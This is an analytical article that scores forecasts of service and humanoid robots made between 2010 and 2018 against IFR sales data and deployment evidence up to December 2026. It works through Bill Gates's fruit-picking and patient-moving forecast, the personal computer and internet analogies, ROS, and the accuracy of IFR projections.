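# How well did 2010s forecasts of humanoid and service robots hold up?

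## What counts as a service robot, and how a forecast is scored

A service robot is a machine that does useful work for people or equipment outside industrial production. It may vacuum a living room, carry meals through a hospital or bring shelves to a warehouse worker. Between about 2010 and 2018, companies, governments, market analysts, authors and researchers published many forecasts of how many people would buy such robots, what the robots would be able to do, and when. Most of the dates they gave have now passed.

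By December 2026, forecasters who had expected many more wheeled machines doing one job each, such as moving goods or cleaning floors, were broadly right. Those who had expected machines to handle varied objects, or people, about as well as a person does were mostly wrong, because nobody had built a machine that could do the work by the dates they gave. That group includes most of the hopes for humanoid robots.

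### Who defines a robot, and who counts them

The current robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that travels, handles things or positions them with some degree of autonomy. Autonomy means doing the intended task based on the machine's own state and sensors, without a person stepping in. A service robot is a robot, in personal or professional use, that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. A remote-controlled arm that a person steers throughout is not autonomous, so ISO calls it a "robotic device" instead.

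The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes yearly robot statistics that follow ISO's definitions with some changes, described in *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025). ISO separates personal from professional use without defining either, and its lists of examples overlap (cleaning and cooking appear in both). The IFR therefore classifies service robots by who can run them. A layperson can set up and safely operate a consumer service robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or an automated wheelchair. A professional service robot, such as a delivery robot, a firefighting robot or a machine that cleans station floors, needs a trained operator, though the training may amount to workplace safety instruction.

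Some of the IFR's other classification rules affect how old forecasts compare with current figures. It counts self-navigating warehouse carriers as service robots, even when they work in factories. If the maker mounts an arm on one, the IFR counts the carrier as a service robot and the arm as an industrial robot. It excludes military robots, nearly all drones, and self-driving cars and buses, which it regards as part of the car industry. Since the 2024 edition of its report, it has also counted medical robots separately; surgical robots were previously counted as professional service robots. A 2012 forecast for "professional service robots" may therefore include surgical robots, while the current figure does not.

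The official wording for humanoid robots is newer than most of the forecasts. ISO (2025), a December 2025 draft revision of the vocabulary, describes a humanoid as having a body, head and limbs and "looking and moving like a human". According to a note in the draft, moving covers both travelling on the lower limbs and handling things with the upper ones. Read strictly, this excludes machines with a head and arms on a wheeled base, which companies sold and advertised as humanoids in the 2010s. The companies' wider usage fits the forecasts better, so "humanoid" here means a robot with a torso, arms and head like a person's, on legs or on wheels.

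### The field around 2012

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) gives the best snapshot of the starting point. Eight universities and an industry consortium organised this research agenda, and more than 160 people from industry, universities and government took part in its five workshops in the second half of 2012. Its chapter on service robots, citing IFR statistics, reported more than 110,000 professional robots in use. Vacuum cleaners dominated in homes. The American company iRobot had sold over 6 million Roombas, in a market growing by more than 60% a year. People had also bought over 4 million leisure robots, such as artificial pets, in five years. Sales of service robots of all kinds came to an estimated $4.2 billion in 2011.

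The participants were more reserved about what the machines could do than those numbers might suggest. They regarded mobility as a success, with robots already guiding museum visitors and driving themselves in competitions run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Robot arms worked well on factory floors and in assembly cells, where engineers control everything around them, but could not cope with the variety of an ordinary room. Robots could locate objects but had little ability to identify them. The participants' two examples of working products show the range at the time. A surgeon steers the da Vinci surgical system from a console, while the Roomba works alone but only cleans floors. The participants agreed that a wide variety of applications with general autonomy was still 10 to 15 years away.

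Sales have grown a great deal since then. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000 professional service robots and almost 34.2 million consumer robots. Of the professional robots, 117,500 moved goods. Sales of full-size humanoids, meaning those taller than 140 centimetres, were about 7,000.

The 250,000 figure is one year's sales, while the 110,000 figure is every machine then in use. Professional robots last more than a year, so the field much more than doubled. How much more is hard to tell, because the IFR surveys a different set of firms each time. Its 2025 edition used data from 294 of 944 known suppliers, 51 of which had not yet sold anything, and its 2026 edition used data from 238. The IFR does not scale the sample up to the whole industry, and it strongly discourages combining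 figures from different editions into a series. Müller and colleagues advise reading the numbers as a minimum.

The IFR found that nearly 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, and it probably missed some. Sales would have reached a forecast of 200,000, and a forecast of 300,000 could not be ruled out, because firms that did not answer the survey may have sold the difference. Forecasts a little above the published count therefore deserve some benefit of the doubt, but not those ten times too high.

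### Seven verdicts

Every forecast gets one of seven verdicts, with December 2026 as the cut-off.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met early | The thing happened clearly before the date |
| Met on time | It happened by the date, or within the range of years given |
| Met late | The date passed first, but it had happened by December 2026 |
| Met in a narrower form | Something of the kind happened, but in fewer places, with easier objects, or with a person doing part of the work |
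| Not met | The date has passed and it has not happened |
| Not yet due | The date lies after December 2026 and it has not happened |
| Cannot be scored | There is no date, or no test that two readers would apply in the same way |

A forecast's deadline is usually easy to establish, although "in the next decade" has to be counted from the day someone said it, and a report can appear a year or more after the meeting behind it. Quantities are harder because they can measure different things. The roadmap's figures for 2011 and 2012 include 110,000 machines in use, 6 million sales by one brand over a decade, and $4.2 billion in revenue for one year. A forecast that "the market" will grow fivefold could refer to any of these, and prices fall, so unit sales may rise fivefold while revenue does not.

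A forecast's verdict often depends on its wording. "Available", "in use", "common" and "solved" are four different claims, and a single hotel with a robot at the front desk satisfies only the weaker ones. The roadmap's summary of findings forecasts that robotics will become as ubiquitous "over the next decades" as computer technology was in 2013. Nobody can score this, because it gives no year or measure of ubiquity, and a reader in 2040 could defend either verdict. The forecast may be sincere and may even turn out true, but marking it right or wrong would be arbitrary.

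Many robots that appear to work alone have a remote operator, who steers the machine all the time or takes over when it gets stuck. According to the IFR, most uses of humanoids in 2025 were specialised and often required this kind of teleoperation. The roadmap's participants had expected similar hybrid systems, in which the robot does what it can and a human acts over the internet when needed. A remote operator makes no difference to a company's forecast that it would sell 1,000 robots. But if a forecast said robots would do a job without staff, and staff now operate them remotely, it is met only in the narrower sense that no staff are on site. For surgery, rescue work and home care, the IFR counts even steered devices with little or no autonomy as service robots.

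### "By" and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, marked his forecasts with labels such as "BY" a given year and "NET", for "no earlier than". The choice of label affects how often a forecaster is right, independently of how much they know.

A hospital might buy a robot only if it can do the task, do it safely, do it fast enough and cost less than the staff it relieves. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met by 2025, and the four are independent, the chance that all are met in time is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A forecast of "by 2025" would then be right about one time in four, and a forecast of "no earlier than 2026" about three times in four, even if both were based on the same information. The conditions tend to improve together, which raises the chance to somewhere between 24% and 70% and shrinks the sceptical forecast's advantage.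 That advantage does not usually vanish, because a useful robot tends to need more than four things to go right, and a single failure is enough to delay it. If the robot never arrives, every "no earlier than" forecast about it is correct and every "by" forecast is wrong.

A high hit rate on "no earlier than" forecasts is weak evidence of skill, because anyone could have predicted in 2015 that no household would own a robot butler before 2016. Such a forecast becomes informative when other people at the time were publicly promising the same thing sooner, because one side had to be wrong. A "no earlier than" forecast counts as "met on time" if the stated year arrived before the development did, and "not met" if the development came first.

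Some statements can be read as either a promise or a warning, and the two readings would be scored differently. The roadmap participants' estimate of "10 to 15 years away", counted from 2013, gives 2023 to 2028. An investor could take it as a promise of general-purpose robots by 2028, while a cautious engineer could take it as a warning not to expect them before 2023.

### A worked example: Bill Gates in 2015

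In a public question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates what the next 30 years held for technology and what personal computing would look like in 2045. Gates, who had compared robotics with the early personal computer business in a 2007 article, expected more progress in the next 30 years than ever. "Even in the next 10", he wrote, vision, speech understanding and translation would be very good. In the next sentence he wrote that "mechanical robot tasks" such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient "will be solved". He added that people would use robots very extensively once robots could see and move easily. The Mary Sue's *Bill Gates Says Vaccines Are the Best Thing for Developing Countries* includes his full reply.

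The first difficulty is the date, because the sentence about fruit and patients doesn't give one. Design News (2015) took "next 10" to mean ten years and put the robot tasks directly after it. Softpedia (2015) reported the same words as a forecast that robots would be here in about 30 years. The ten-year reading is more natural, because the robot sentence directly follows "the next 10" and shares its future tense, while 2045 appears two sentences earlier. On that reading the forecast fell due in January 2025. On the 30-year reading, both robot tasks would be marked "not yet due".

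The software forecast in the same answer held up well. By January 2025 ordinary phones transcribed speech and translated between dozens of languages, and "very good" is a fair description. The last remark, about extensive use, cannot be scored because it depends on a condition with no date.

Fruit picking should count as "solved" when a grower can buy a machine that does the job at a cost that makes sense. Picking fruit in a trial is too weak a test, because robots had done that long before Gates spoke, and his forecast would have been true on the day he made it. *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting* (Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, 2025) traces robotic harvesters back four decades, from laboratory prototypes to the machines of today's start-ups.

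By that test, it had not happened in 2025. Vougioukas and colleagues found that prototypes achieved moderate success but were still limited by speed, reliability and cost. Performance is measured by the share of the fruit that the robot picks and the time it takes per pick, and both depend heavily on the tree. A traditional dense canopy hides the fruit. Growers can train trees into flat "fruiting walls" that expose it, but replanting an orchard is slow. In a talk at the University of California, Davis, summarised by the food research institute AIFS, Vougioukas put the share of apples harvested by machine at close to zero and said that a farmer cannot simply order a harvester, despite what online videos suggest.

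Cost explains part of this. In *Economic Viability of Robotic Fruit Harvesters*, Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues (2025) modelled the profit from harvesting apples by hand and by robot, using the performance that developers expected of their prototypes. They found that a grower could spend $248.42 per acre per year on the robot and make the same profit as with hand picking. For a 100-acre orchard, that is roughly $25,000 a year, which is very little for a machine with several arms and cameras. Slightly faster picking, a larger share of fruit picked or less bruising would raise that amount considerably, so the result measures how far the prototypes had to go and does not rule them out.

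Strawberries are harder to see and spoil more easily. A team led from Washington State University built a picker with soft silicone fingers and a fan that blows the leaves aside. According to Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries*, it detected berries correctly 80% of the time but took an average of 20 seconds to find and pick one. Zixuan He, who designed it, told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that it would not fully replace manual labour for now but could help growers who are short of workers.

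Companies make bolder claims. DailyRobotics, an Israeli start-up, told AgFunderNews (*DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*) that its machine picks about 30 kilograms an hour, two to three times as fast as a person, and bruises around 4% of the fruit. These are the company's own figures, from before its first commercial deployment, planned for California in April 2026. Most of its competitors were still running trials. *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, October 2026) describes a jam maker's farm in Essex where robots treat the plants with ultraviolet light against disease, while picking robots still struggle to match people at spotting ripe berries and harvesting them quickly without damage.

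Robotic apple picking may be closer to commercial use. Clarridge (2026), in *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers*, reported on a prototype from AgriDynamics Robotics whose arms each take three to four seconds per apple. AgriDynamics plans to refine the machine at a Yakima Valley site that opens in spring 2027. Danny Bernstein, whose company will run the site, said each arm nearly matches the pace of a skilled picker. Growers there have a strong reason to want the machine, since labour makes up 50% to 57% of the variable cost of a Washington apple. But the head of the state's tree fruit research commission told Clarridge that they will not invest in robots until someone has tested them locally. A trade broadcast, AG Information Network of the West's *Agridynamics Robotics Apple Picker*, described the machine as one that "could soon be available".

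The forecast's score is "not met." "Met in a narrower form" would be too generous, because the narrower achievement, a prototype that picks some fruit slowly, already existed in 2015. If the apple harvesters sell in the next few years, the score could change to "met late."

**Moving a hospital patient.** The wording here is worse, because "moving" could mean wheeling a bed along a corridor or lifting a frail person out of it, which are very different problems. Gates presumably had lifting in mind under "mechanical robot tasks", since that is what wears out nurses. Hospitals have long had motorised hoists for lifting, but a nurse positions the sling, watches the patient and works the controls. A hoist therefore has no autonomy in ISO's terms, and its use does not settle whether the forecast came true.

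The evidence on robots that lift or move patients is indirect, because the IFR's classification has no class for them. It does have separate classes for milking cows, cleaning ships' hulls and fighting fires. The nearest entries are robotic wheelchairs, walkers and exoskeletons for home use. Hospital transport robots go into a class for cargo and goods. A patient-lifting robot that needed a trained operator would go into the residual class, "other medical robots". In the 2025 sales figures, the growth in medical robotics came mainly from surgical systems, of which 8,400 were sold.

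If engineers had solved the task within ten years of the forecast, it would probably have its own line in those tables by now, because the sector is chronically short of staff. The forecast therefore counts as not met, though with less certainty than the one for fruit. The missing category shows that there is no large market, but a few hospitals could still be using a capable machine.

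## Forecasts by analogy with the personal computer and the internet

By the time Bill Gates told Reddit users in 2015 that robots would learn to pick fruit, he had been comparing robotics with the early computer business for at least eight years. He made the comparison at length in January 2007, in Scientific American's *A Robot in Every Home*. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. Robotics today resembles computing in the mid-1970s.
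2. The parts of a robot keep getting cheaper.
3. Someone supplies a shared software platform, so that a program written for one robot runs on others.
4. Developers write useful programs for the platform.
5. Homes fill with robots, as they once filled with personal computers.

Many forecasters of the 2010s made some version of this argument, often with the internet or the smartphone in place of the personal computer. Much of it came true. Sensors and computing became far cheaper, and robot builders got a common platform that many developers adopted. Yet the only robots that people bought for their homes in large numbers were floor cleaners and toys. The argument failed to account for the physical conditions of a home, which a robot has to cope with and a computer does not.

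### Gates and the missing BASIC

Gates compared assembly-line robots in car factories to mainframes. He likened surgical arms, bomb-disposal machines and robot vacuum cleaners to niche products, and hobbyists with Lego robotics kits to the 1970s computer clubs. As in early computing, little of the code written for one robot worked on another, so anyone who built a new robot usually started from scratch.

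Gates argued that Microsoft's programming language BASIC had removed that handicap for personal computers, and that robotics needed an equivalent. After touring university laboratories in 2004, he sent a Microsoft veteran, Tandy Trower, to interview people across the field. Trower reported enthusiasm everywhere and a shortage of good tools. He also passed on a remark by Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon University's entry in a desert race for driverless vehicles, that the hardware was "mostly there" and the software was now the issue.

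Trower's team then built Microsoft Robotics Studio, a kit for writing robot programs. A simple robot program runs as one long loop that reads every sensor, works out what to do, drives the motors and starts again. If a sensor detects the top of a staircase while the program is still calculating wheel speeds, the robot may fall before the program gets back to the sensor. Microsoft's library let programmers run these jobs side by side without writing the very difficult code that this normally takes. Another component split the program into separate processes, which a developer could restart one at a time or move to a nearby PC. The robot itself could then be cheap, because the PC could do the computing.

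Gates wrote that nobody could say when "or even if" the industry would reach critical mass. He also predicted that most robots would look nothing like a humanoid, which has held up well. The forecasts with specific dates in his article came from others. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, and the Japanese Robot Association predicted that personal robots would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion.

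### The internet comparison in the US roadmaps

American researchers preferred to compare robots with the internet. In 2008 and 2009 the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on research agendas, ran the study behind the first national robotics roadmap. The study's organisers reasoned that the internet had changed daily life by connecting computers, but that nearly all of those computers were passive and, unlike robots, could do little in the physical world. *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2009) predicted that "over the next decade or two" robotics would affect daily life at least as much as the internet had.

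*U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009), the Computing Research Association's press announcement of the finished roadmap, made the bolder claim that robots had the potential to become as prevalent as computers in daily American life "within the next decade". It also included the 140 experts' request that Congress raise robotics spending in the next budget and that the White House appoint someone to coordinate policy. A comparison with the internet suited that request, since federal money had paid for the internet's beginnings. Money followed in 2011, when four federal agencies launched the National Robotics Initiative, which the 2013 edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics*, credits to the 2009 roadmap.

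The 2013 edition repeats the comparison with the internet but gives no ten-year date, only "next decades". The ten-year date may therefore have come more from the press release than from the researchers.

### Explosions and inflection points

*Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015) drew an analogy with the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, when animal life diversified very quickly. One theory attributes this to the evolution of eyes. Gill Pratt had just finished running the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, and went on to head the Toyota Research Institute. He thought robots might be near a similar moment. Computing, storage and communications had been improving exponentially for years, and two newer techniques could build on them. Deep learning, in which a neural network learns from very large sets of examples, had recently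 given machines usable sight. In cloud robotics, robots pool what they learn on shared servers.

Pooling matters because robots can share knowledge much faster than people can. Pratt put human communication at around 10 bits per second and a robot's at over a gigabit, roughly 100 million times faster. People need decades of learning before they can add much to common knowledge, whereas a robot could contribute almost as soon as it was switched on. In an interview, *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge* (Thielman, 2015), he imagined a house-cleaning robot that finds an object it does not recognise and queries the other robots over the internet. If none of them can identify it, the robot asks a person, who explains that it is a jar of oil and belongs next to the vinegar. That information is then available to every robot.

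Martin Ford's version is the closest to Gates's. In *Rise of the Robots*, a book about automation and jobs, Ford (2015) likened the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software platform, to Windows and Android. Applications multiplied once computers had a standard operating system and cheap programming tools, and he expected the same of robots. He predicted an "explosive wave of innovation" that would "ultimately" produce robots for nearly every task.

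Most of the forecasts in Ford's opening chapter can't be scored because they rely on words like "ultimately" and "eventually". He writes that a typical fast-food restaurant "may eventually" halve its staff and that a robot that unloads boxes will "very soon" get faster. He did give a time frame for services, where he thought the next decade was likely to bring "an explosion of new forms of service sector automation". According to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a 'rise of the robots'?* (2015), he also told a reporter that no job was certain to be safe if one looked "50 years and beyond".

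Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made forecasts in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that are even harder to check. In the excerpt that Policy Options published, they argue that the building blocks are in place for digital technology to matter as much as the steam engine, and that "we're at an inflection point", a claim vague enough that sceptics and believers could both defend it today. MIT's own article about the book has robots arriving in hotels and hospitals "soon", but exhibitors at a 2013 trade fair that Ford visited were already showing robots that carried medical supplies around hospitals. *Better Than Human*, a 2012 *Wired* essay, had used the same phrase for the moment when machines acquire "smarts", and promised an "epic" robot takeover without giving a date.

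McAfee and Brynjolfsson's next book was more definite. *When the automatons explode*, an excerpt from it, adopts Pratt's Cambrian comparison but adds that human senses, hands and feet will be hard for machines to beat "at least for a few more years". This forecast gives only an earliest date, and it is the only one of the group that leans towards caution.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
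| South Korea's ministry, in Scientific American: a robot in every home | 2013 | Not met |
| Japanese Robot Association, in Scientific American: personal robots worth over $50 billion a year | 2025 | Not met |
| Computing Research Association: robots as prevalent as computers in American life | 2019 | Not met |
| Computing Community Consortium: effect on daily life at least equal to the internet's | 2019 to 2029 | Not yet due |
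| Ford: an explosion of new kinds of service automation | 2025 | Met in a narrower form |
| McAfee and Brynjolfsson: people keep their lead in senses, hands and feet | About 2020 | Met on time |
| Pratt: a rapid spread in the variety and uses of robots | No date | Cannot be scored |

Korea almost certainly missed its target of a robot in every home. The country had about 18 million households in 2013, while the 2013 roadmap's worldwide totals for Roombas and leisure robots come to about 10 million. Even if all of those machines had been in Korea, nearly half of its homes would have had none. Other brands also sold robot vacuums, but surely not enough to make up the difference.

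To reach the Japanese figure of $50 billion, the roughly 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025 would have had to cost an average of about $1,460 each. Most were floor cleaners, which typically sell for a few hundred dollars. Sales missing from the IFR's count probably do not make up the difference.

The American forecast can be compared with computer ownership, which reached nine in ten American households by 2019. Even in 2025, worldwide sales of consumer robots came to only about one for every four homes in the United States. It seems fair to hold the forecasters to their ten-year date, because they used it to persuade in a request for public money. A strict reader could still call the forecast unscorable, because the press release spoke only of "potential".

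Sales of professional service robots grew as Ford expected in the decade to 2025, but largely because of machines that carry goods. The robotic burger kitchens and self-stocking shops that his chapter focuses on remained rare.

### Cheaper parts

Gates was right that sensors and computing would get cheap. When he wrote, the price of a laser range finder, which measures distances, had already fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000. In 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 games accessory with three-dimensional vision, and Ford describes researchers and hobbyists fitting it to robots within weeks. McAfee and Brynjolfsson report an even steeper drop. Chris Anderson, who ran a drone company, showed them a 1990s motion sensor that had cost $10,000 and tracked one axis of movement. His drones needed the equivalent of 24 of these, and by then chips costing about three dollars did the job.

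Anderson credited the smartphone industry. Phone makers bought cameras, motion sensors and batteries by the hundred million, which let drone makers buy the same parts very cheaply. But phones don't need robotic joints, and no other mass-market product was driving down the price of joints that are strong, precise and gentle at the same time. The prototypes in Pratt's contest cost between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars each. Pratt told Thielman that costs would drop steeply once someone matched the technology to a market, which is plausible but circular, because few markets open up at those prices.

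Some robots became cheaper. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that Brooks's company Rethink Robotics sold in the 2010s, cost less than a year's wages for an American factory worker. Delta Electronics of Taiwan hoped to sell a one-armed machine for about $10,000. Few households bought an arm, but price was not the only reason, since people spend that much on used cars and an arm at that price still could not clear a dinner table.

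*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that AI chips double in computing per dollar about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robot technology, it guesses a doubling time of one to four years. Over a decade, a two-year doubling multiplies performance by 32, while a four-year doubling multiplies it by less than six. At the fast end of the range, robots would keep up with chips, but even then they would improve more slowly than chips and algorithms combined, which is the relevant comparison for forecasts that assume robots will improve as fast as software.

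Moving parts also break. Suppose each motor or joint in a robot fails on average once in ten years. A robot vacuum cleaner with four motors then needs a repair about once every two and a half years. A humanoid with 30 joints needs about three a year, and it is heavier, more expensive to repair and more dangerous when it fails. Personal computers had few moving parts and lost most of them as memory chips replaced disks, whereas robots generally need more moving parts as they become more capable.

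### A platform, but not Microsoft's

Microsoft announced the fourth version of its robotics kit on its robotics blog on 8 March 2012. Later posts covered a home-robot competition and a local fair for hobbyists, and they stopped that June. In September 2014, during a round of about 18,000 job cuts, a member of the robotics team wrote on Twitter that Microsoft had closed it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft layoffs claims Robotics Research team over the weekend* (2014). Microsoft had left the robotics business seven and a half years after Gates drew the analogy in his article.

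Researchers at Stanford University conceived the Robot Operating System (ROS), and Willow Garage, a small company that made robots for universities, developed it. Anyone could use or modify it for free. In a magazine article, IEEE (2013), the engineers' association, blamed the slow spread of robots partly on the lack of a standard platform and presented ROS as the remedy. Despite its name, ROS is mostly a framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. It supplies and coordinates ready-made modules for common jobs such as recognising objects. A team that has written a better object recogniser can swap it in without changing the code that drives the wheels.

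This is close to what Gates had asked for, and developers did build on it. Ford counted thousands of software components for ROS as of 2013 and noted that a complete mobile robot kit with a Kinect cost about $1,200. *6 Ways Cloud Robotics Will Change the World*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, extended the analogy by including a robot app store in its list.

Software written for ROS was mainly useful to other robot developers. A personal computer in 1980 already had the keyboard, screen and memory that a spreadsheet or word processor needed, so a new program could immediately give it a new use. But no software can make a $1,200 robot with wheels and a camera wash dishes.

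### The same program in a different room

Copying a program costs almost nothing, and a spreadsheet program works equally well in every office because keystrokes and numbers are the same everywhere. A robot's program is just as cheap to copy, but its input is the room around it, and every room is different. A routine that picks up mugs in a laboratory has to handle different mugs in other kitchens, some of them wet, upside down or half hidden behind a kettle. ROS gives every module the same format for camera images, but it does not reduce this variation.

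Ford saw this even while he was predicting the explosion. His book opens with a robot from the start-up Industrial Perception that unloads untidy stacks of boxes, which he calls remarkable. Later he points out that the robot's skill was still limited to boxes, while a robot maid would have to recognise an almost unlimited number of objects, some tangled together, and decide what to do with each.

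A household robot's mistakes can also do more harm than a program crash in the 1980s, which lost some typing, because they may leave broken glass on a floor where children play. If a robot handles each object correctly 99% of the time, it will tidy a messy living room of 100 objects without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time, which still means a mistake every week or two if it tidies daily.

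The analogy works where people have made the robots' surroundings identical from site to site. The economist David Autor calls this "environmental control", which means simplifying the surroundings until a simple machine can work in them. Amazon's warehouse robots steer by a grid of barcodes on the floor. They slide under a rack, lift it and carry it to a worker, who finds and grasps the products. Amazon could build the same floor in every warehouse, so the same software ran in all of them. McAfee and Brynjolfsson noted that the company had not yet found a mechanical hand that could reliably pick every product off a shelf. At the Ducati factory in Italy, McAfee watched one person assemble each motorcycle engine with almost no automation, because the work required walking, reaching into tight spaces and a fine sense of touch.

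Home robots succeeded on floors, the part of a home that comes closest to being standard. Even the newer humanoids began with standard objects. *We Are Not There Yet* (Guo, 2025) lists Agility's Digit among the commercially viable humanoids. At Amazon, Digit recycles empty totes, which are all the same kind of box.

Henrik Christensen, who led the roadmaps, said at the launch of the 2016 edition that the most advanced robots had the grasping abilities of a one-year-old, according to I-Connect007's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap Calls for Regulation, Research and Education*. That was nine years after Gates's article, and by then ROS and cheap 3D cameras had been available for years.

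### Pooled data and Pratt's mechanism

Pratt's argument is harder to dismiss than Gates's because it offers a way for robots to handle the variety of objects in a room. If robots learn from examples, nobody has to write a rule for every mug. In a passage reprinted by the blog Afflictor, Pratt discusses an objection from Brooks. Brooks objected that chess programs beat every human player but cannot play noughts and crosses, and that robots might likewise keep improving at single tasks while most tasks remained unsolved. Pratt replied that programmers build the rules of chess into a chess program, whereas deep learning uses general methods with little knowledge of any one subject, so progress in one area could carry over to others.

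For about eight years, the evidence favored Brooks. That began to change in 2023, when researchers from 21 institutions, including Google DeepMind, combined more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot into a shared dataset called Open X-Embodiment. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the shared data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the model each had built for its own robot. Skills learned on one kind of robot were transferring to others, which is roughly what Gates had wanted from a robot BASIC.

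But a million movements is a small number. If each lasts ten seconds, they add up to less than four months of one robot running continuously, which is less time than a baby spends awake in its first year. Language models could learn from text that people had been writing for decades for other reasons, but nobody had been recording what hands feel when they open a jar. Pratt's gigabit connection lets robots share experience quickly, but they still have to gather it in real time, often with a person controlling them.

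Pratt's cycle also needs a way to start, because robots get better as more of them work and share what they learn, but people will not buy many until they work well. Tesla avoided this problem because its customers wanted a car anyway, and the cars could share data about roadside objects during ordinary driving. Buyers have no such separate reason to want a household robot with arms. The contest that Pratt ran in 2015 showed that such machines were still far from being worth their cost. Twenty-three teams tried eight tasks, such as opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs, and only three teams completed them all, according to Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers. People supervised the robots throughout, and Pratt called them "mostly puppets with a little bit of smarts in them".

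He gave no date for the "explosion", so his forecast can't be said to have got the date wrong. "The timing of tipping points is hard to predict", he wrote, in a line quoted by Hsu in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*. Readers who expected the explosion within a few years inferred that themselves, perhaps partly because of the title.

Pratt was partly right about the mechanism. Deep learning did give robots sight, and robots trained on shared data do learn new tasks faster. But in his jar-of-oil story, robots learn mainly from one another. A robot of the 2020s recognises a jar of oil because it uses a model trained on people's photographs and captions, and it learns to grasp the jar largely from human demonstrations. Learning from people was one of four ideas on Pratt's list, and it has mattered more than robots teaching each other. The Cambrian comparison also misled by treating sight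 as the decisive step, since robots could see well years before they could handle objects well.

Whether pooled data will now do for robots what cheap chips did for computers depends mostly on reliability. McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, a conversation with Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, describes the challenge as shifting from what robots can do in theory to how dependably they work alongside people. Pratt has also become more guarded. In *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, his institute, TRI, reports him as saying that better AI is moving humanoids forward but that limited data, the lack of real reasoning and cycles of hype still hold back large-scale use. The fleets that could supply the missing data consist mostly of carts and floor cleaners, which don't pick up objects.

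## Forecasts from market growth and investment

Many forecasters of the 2010s predicted total future sales by extrapolating from yearly sales statistics, which carts and floor cleaners dominate. Others concluded that useful robots must be near because venture capitalists were investing in robotics and large companies were buying small robotics companies.

Extrapolating from past growth worked well for several years. In the early and mid-2010s the IFR projected strong growth, and robot makers usually exceeded its projections. Then the IFR assumed an exceptional year's growth would continue and projected a million professional service robots for 2022, about six times the number it later counted. Investment was a poor guide throughout, because it can be sensible to invest in a company that will probably fail.

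### What the IFR projected and what it counted

Each autumn the IFR publishes the previous year's sales and a projection for the next few years. Its mid-2010s projections relied on what robot makers told it. According to Robohub's *IFR predicts double digit growth for service robots through 2018* (2015), the IFR considered these projections conservative because companies usually report expected sales only for products they already sell or are about to launch.

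The table below compares the projections with later counts. The 2012 projection comes from a slide reproduced in Computer & Automation's *Results of the study World Robotics 2012 Service Robots*, and the 2013 projections come from World Robotics' *Executive Summary* (2013). Robohub reported the 2015 edition's figures for 2018. The other figures come from a round-up by The Robot Report and from the IFR's *Publication of World Robotics 2016* (2016), *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) and *Presentation Service Robots 2020 Report* (2020).

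The recorded totals are sums of the IFR's yearly counts. Some are ranges because the IFR often revised a year's count in its next edition. Where it gave only one year's count and the growth rate, the previous year's count is calculated from those two figures. For example, 8.5 million consumer robots in 2017, up 25%, implies 6.8 million in 2016.

| Edition | Period | Professional: projected | Professional: recorded | Consumer: projected | Consumer: recorded | Verdict |
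|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2012 to 2015 | 93,800 | 103,000 to 112,000 | – | – | Met on time |
| 2013 | 2013 to 2016 | 94,800 | 146,000 to 155,000 | 22 million | 20.6 million | Professional met early, consumer met on time |
| 2015 | 2018 only | 36,750 | 131,000 to 271,000 | 12.25 million | 16 to 17 million | Professional met early, consumer met on time |
| 2016 | 2016 to 2019 | 333,000 | 393,000 to 671,000 | 42 million | 55 to 58 million | Met on time |
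| 2017 | 2018 to 2020 | – | – | 32 million (household tasks only) | 48 million | Met on time |
| 2019 | 2022 only | 1,019,300 | 158,000 | 61.1 million | 34.2 million even in 2025 | Not met |
| 2020 | 2023 only | 537,000 | 183,000 to 205,000 | 55.3 million | 18 million | Not met |

The consumer total for 2013 to 2016 fell about 6% short of the projection, but the forecast still counts as met because the IFR admits that its survey is far from covering all household robots. Robohub's figure of 36,750 robots for 2018 is doubtful because the article gives a growth rate of 19% a year, which would turn the 24,207 robots of 2014 into about 48,500. The printed figure fits 11% a year, the rate the article gives for revenue. Makers had passed both numbers by 2016, so the verdict is the same with either.

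### Which products carried the totals

The IFR's 2013 projection of unit sales was too low, largely because the IFR did not foresee the rise of robots that carry goods. World Robotics projected that military robots (28,000, mostly drones) and milking robots (24,500) would make up 55% of professional sales over the following four years. In 2012, makers sold only 1,376 logistics systems, which move goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals. They sold 19,000 in 2015, and the IFR's *Service robots global sales value up 39 percent* puts the 2017 figure at 69,000, or 63% of all professional robots sold. Makers sold about 5,300 milking robots in 2016, slightly below the pace the IFR had projected.

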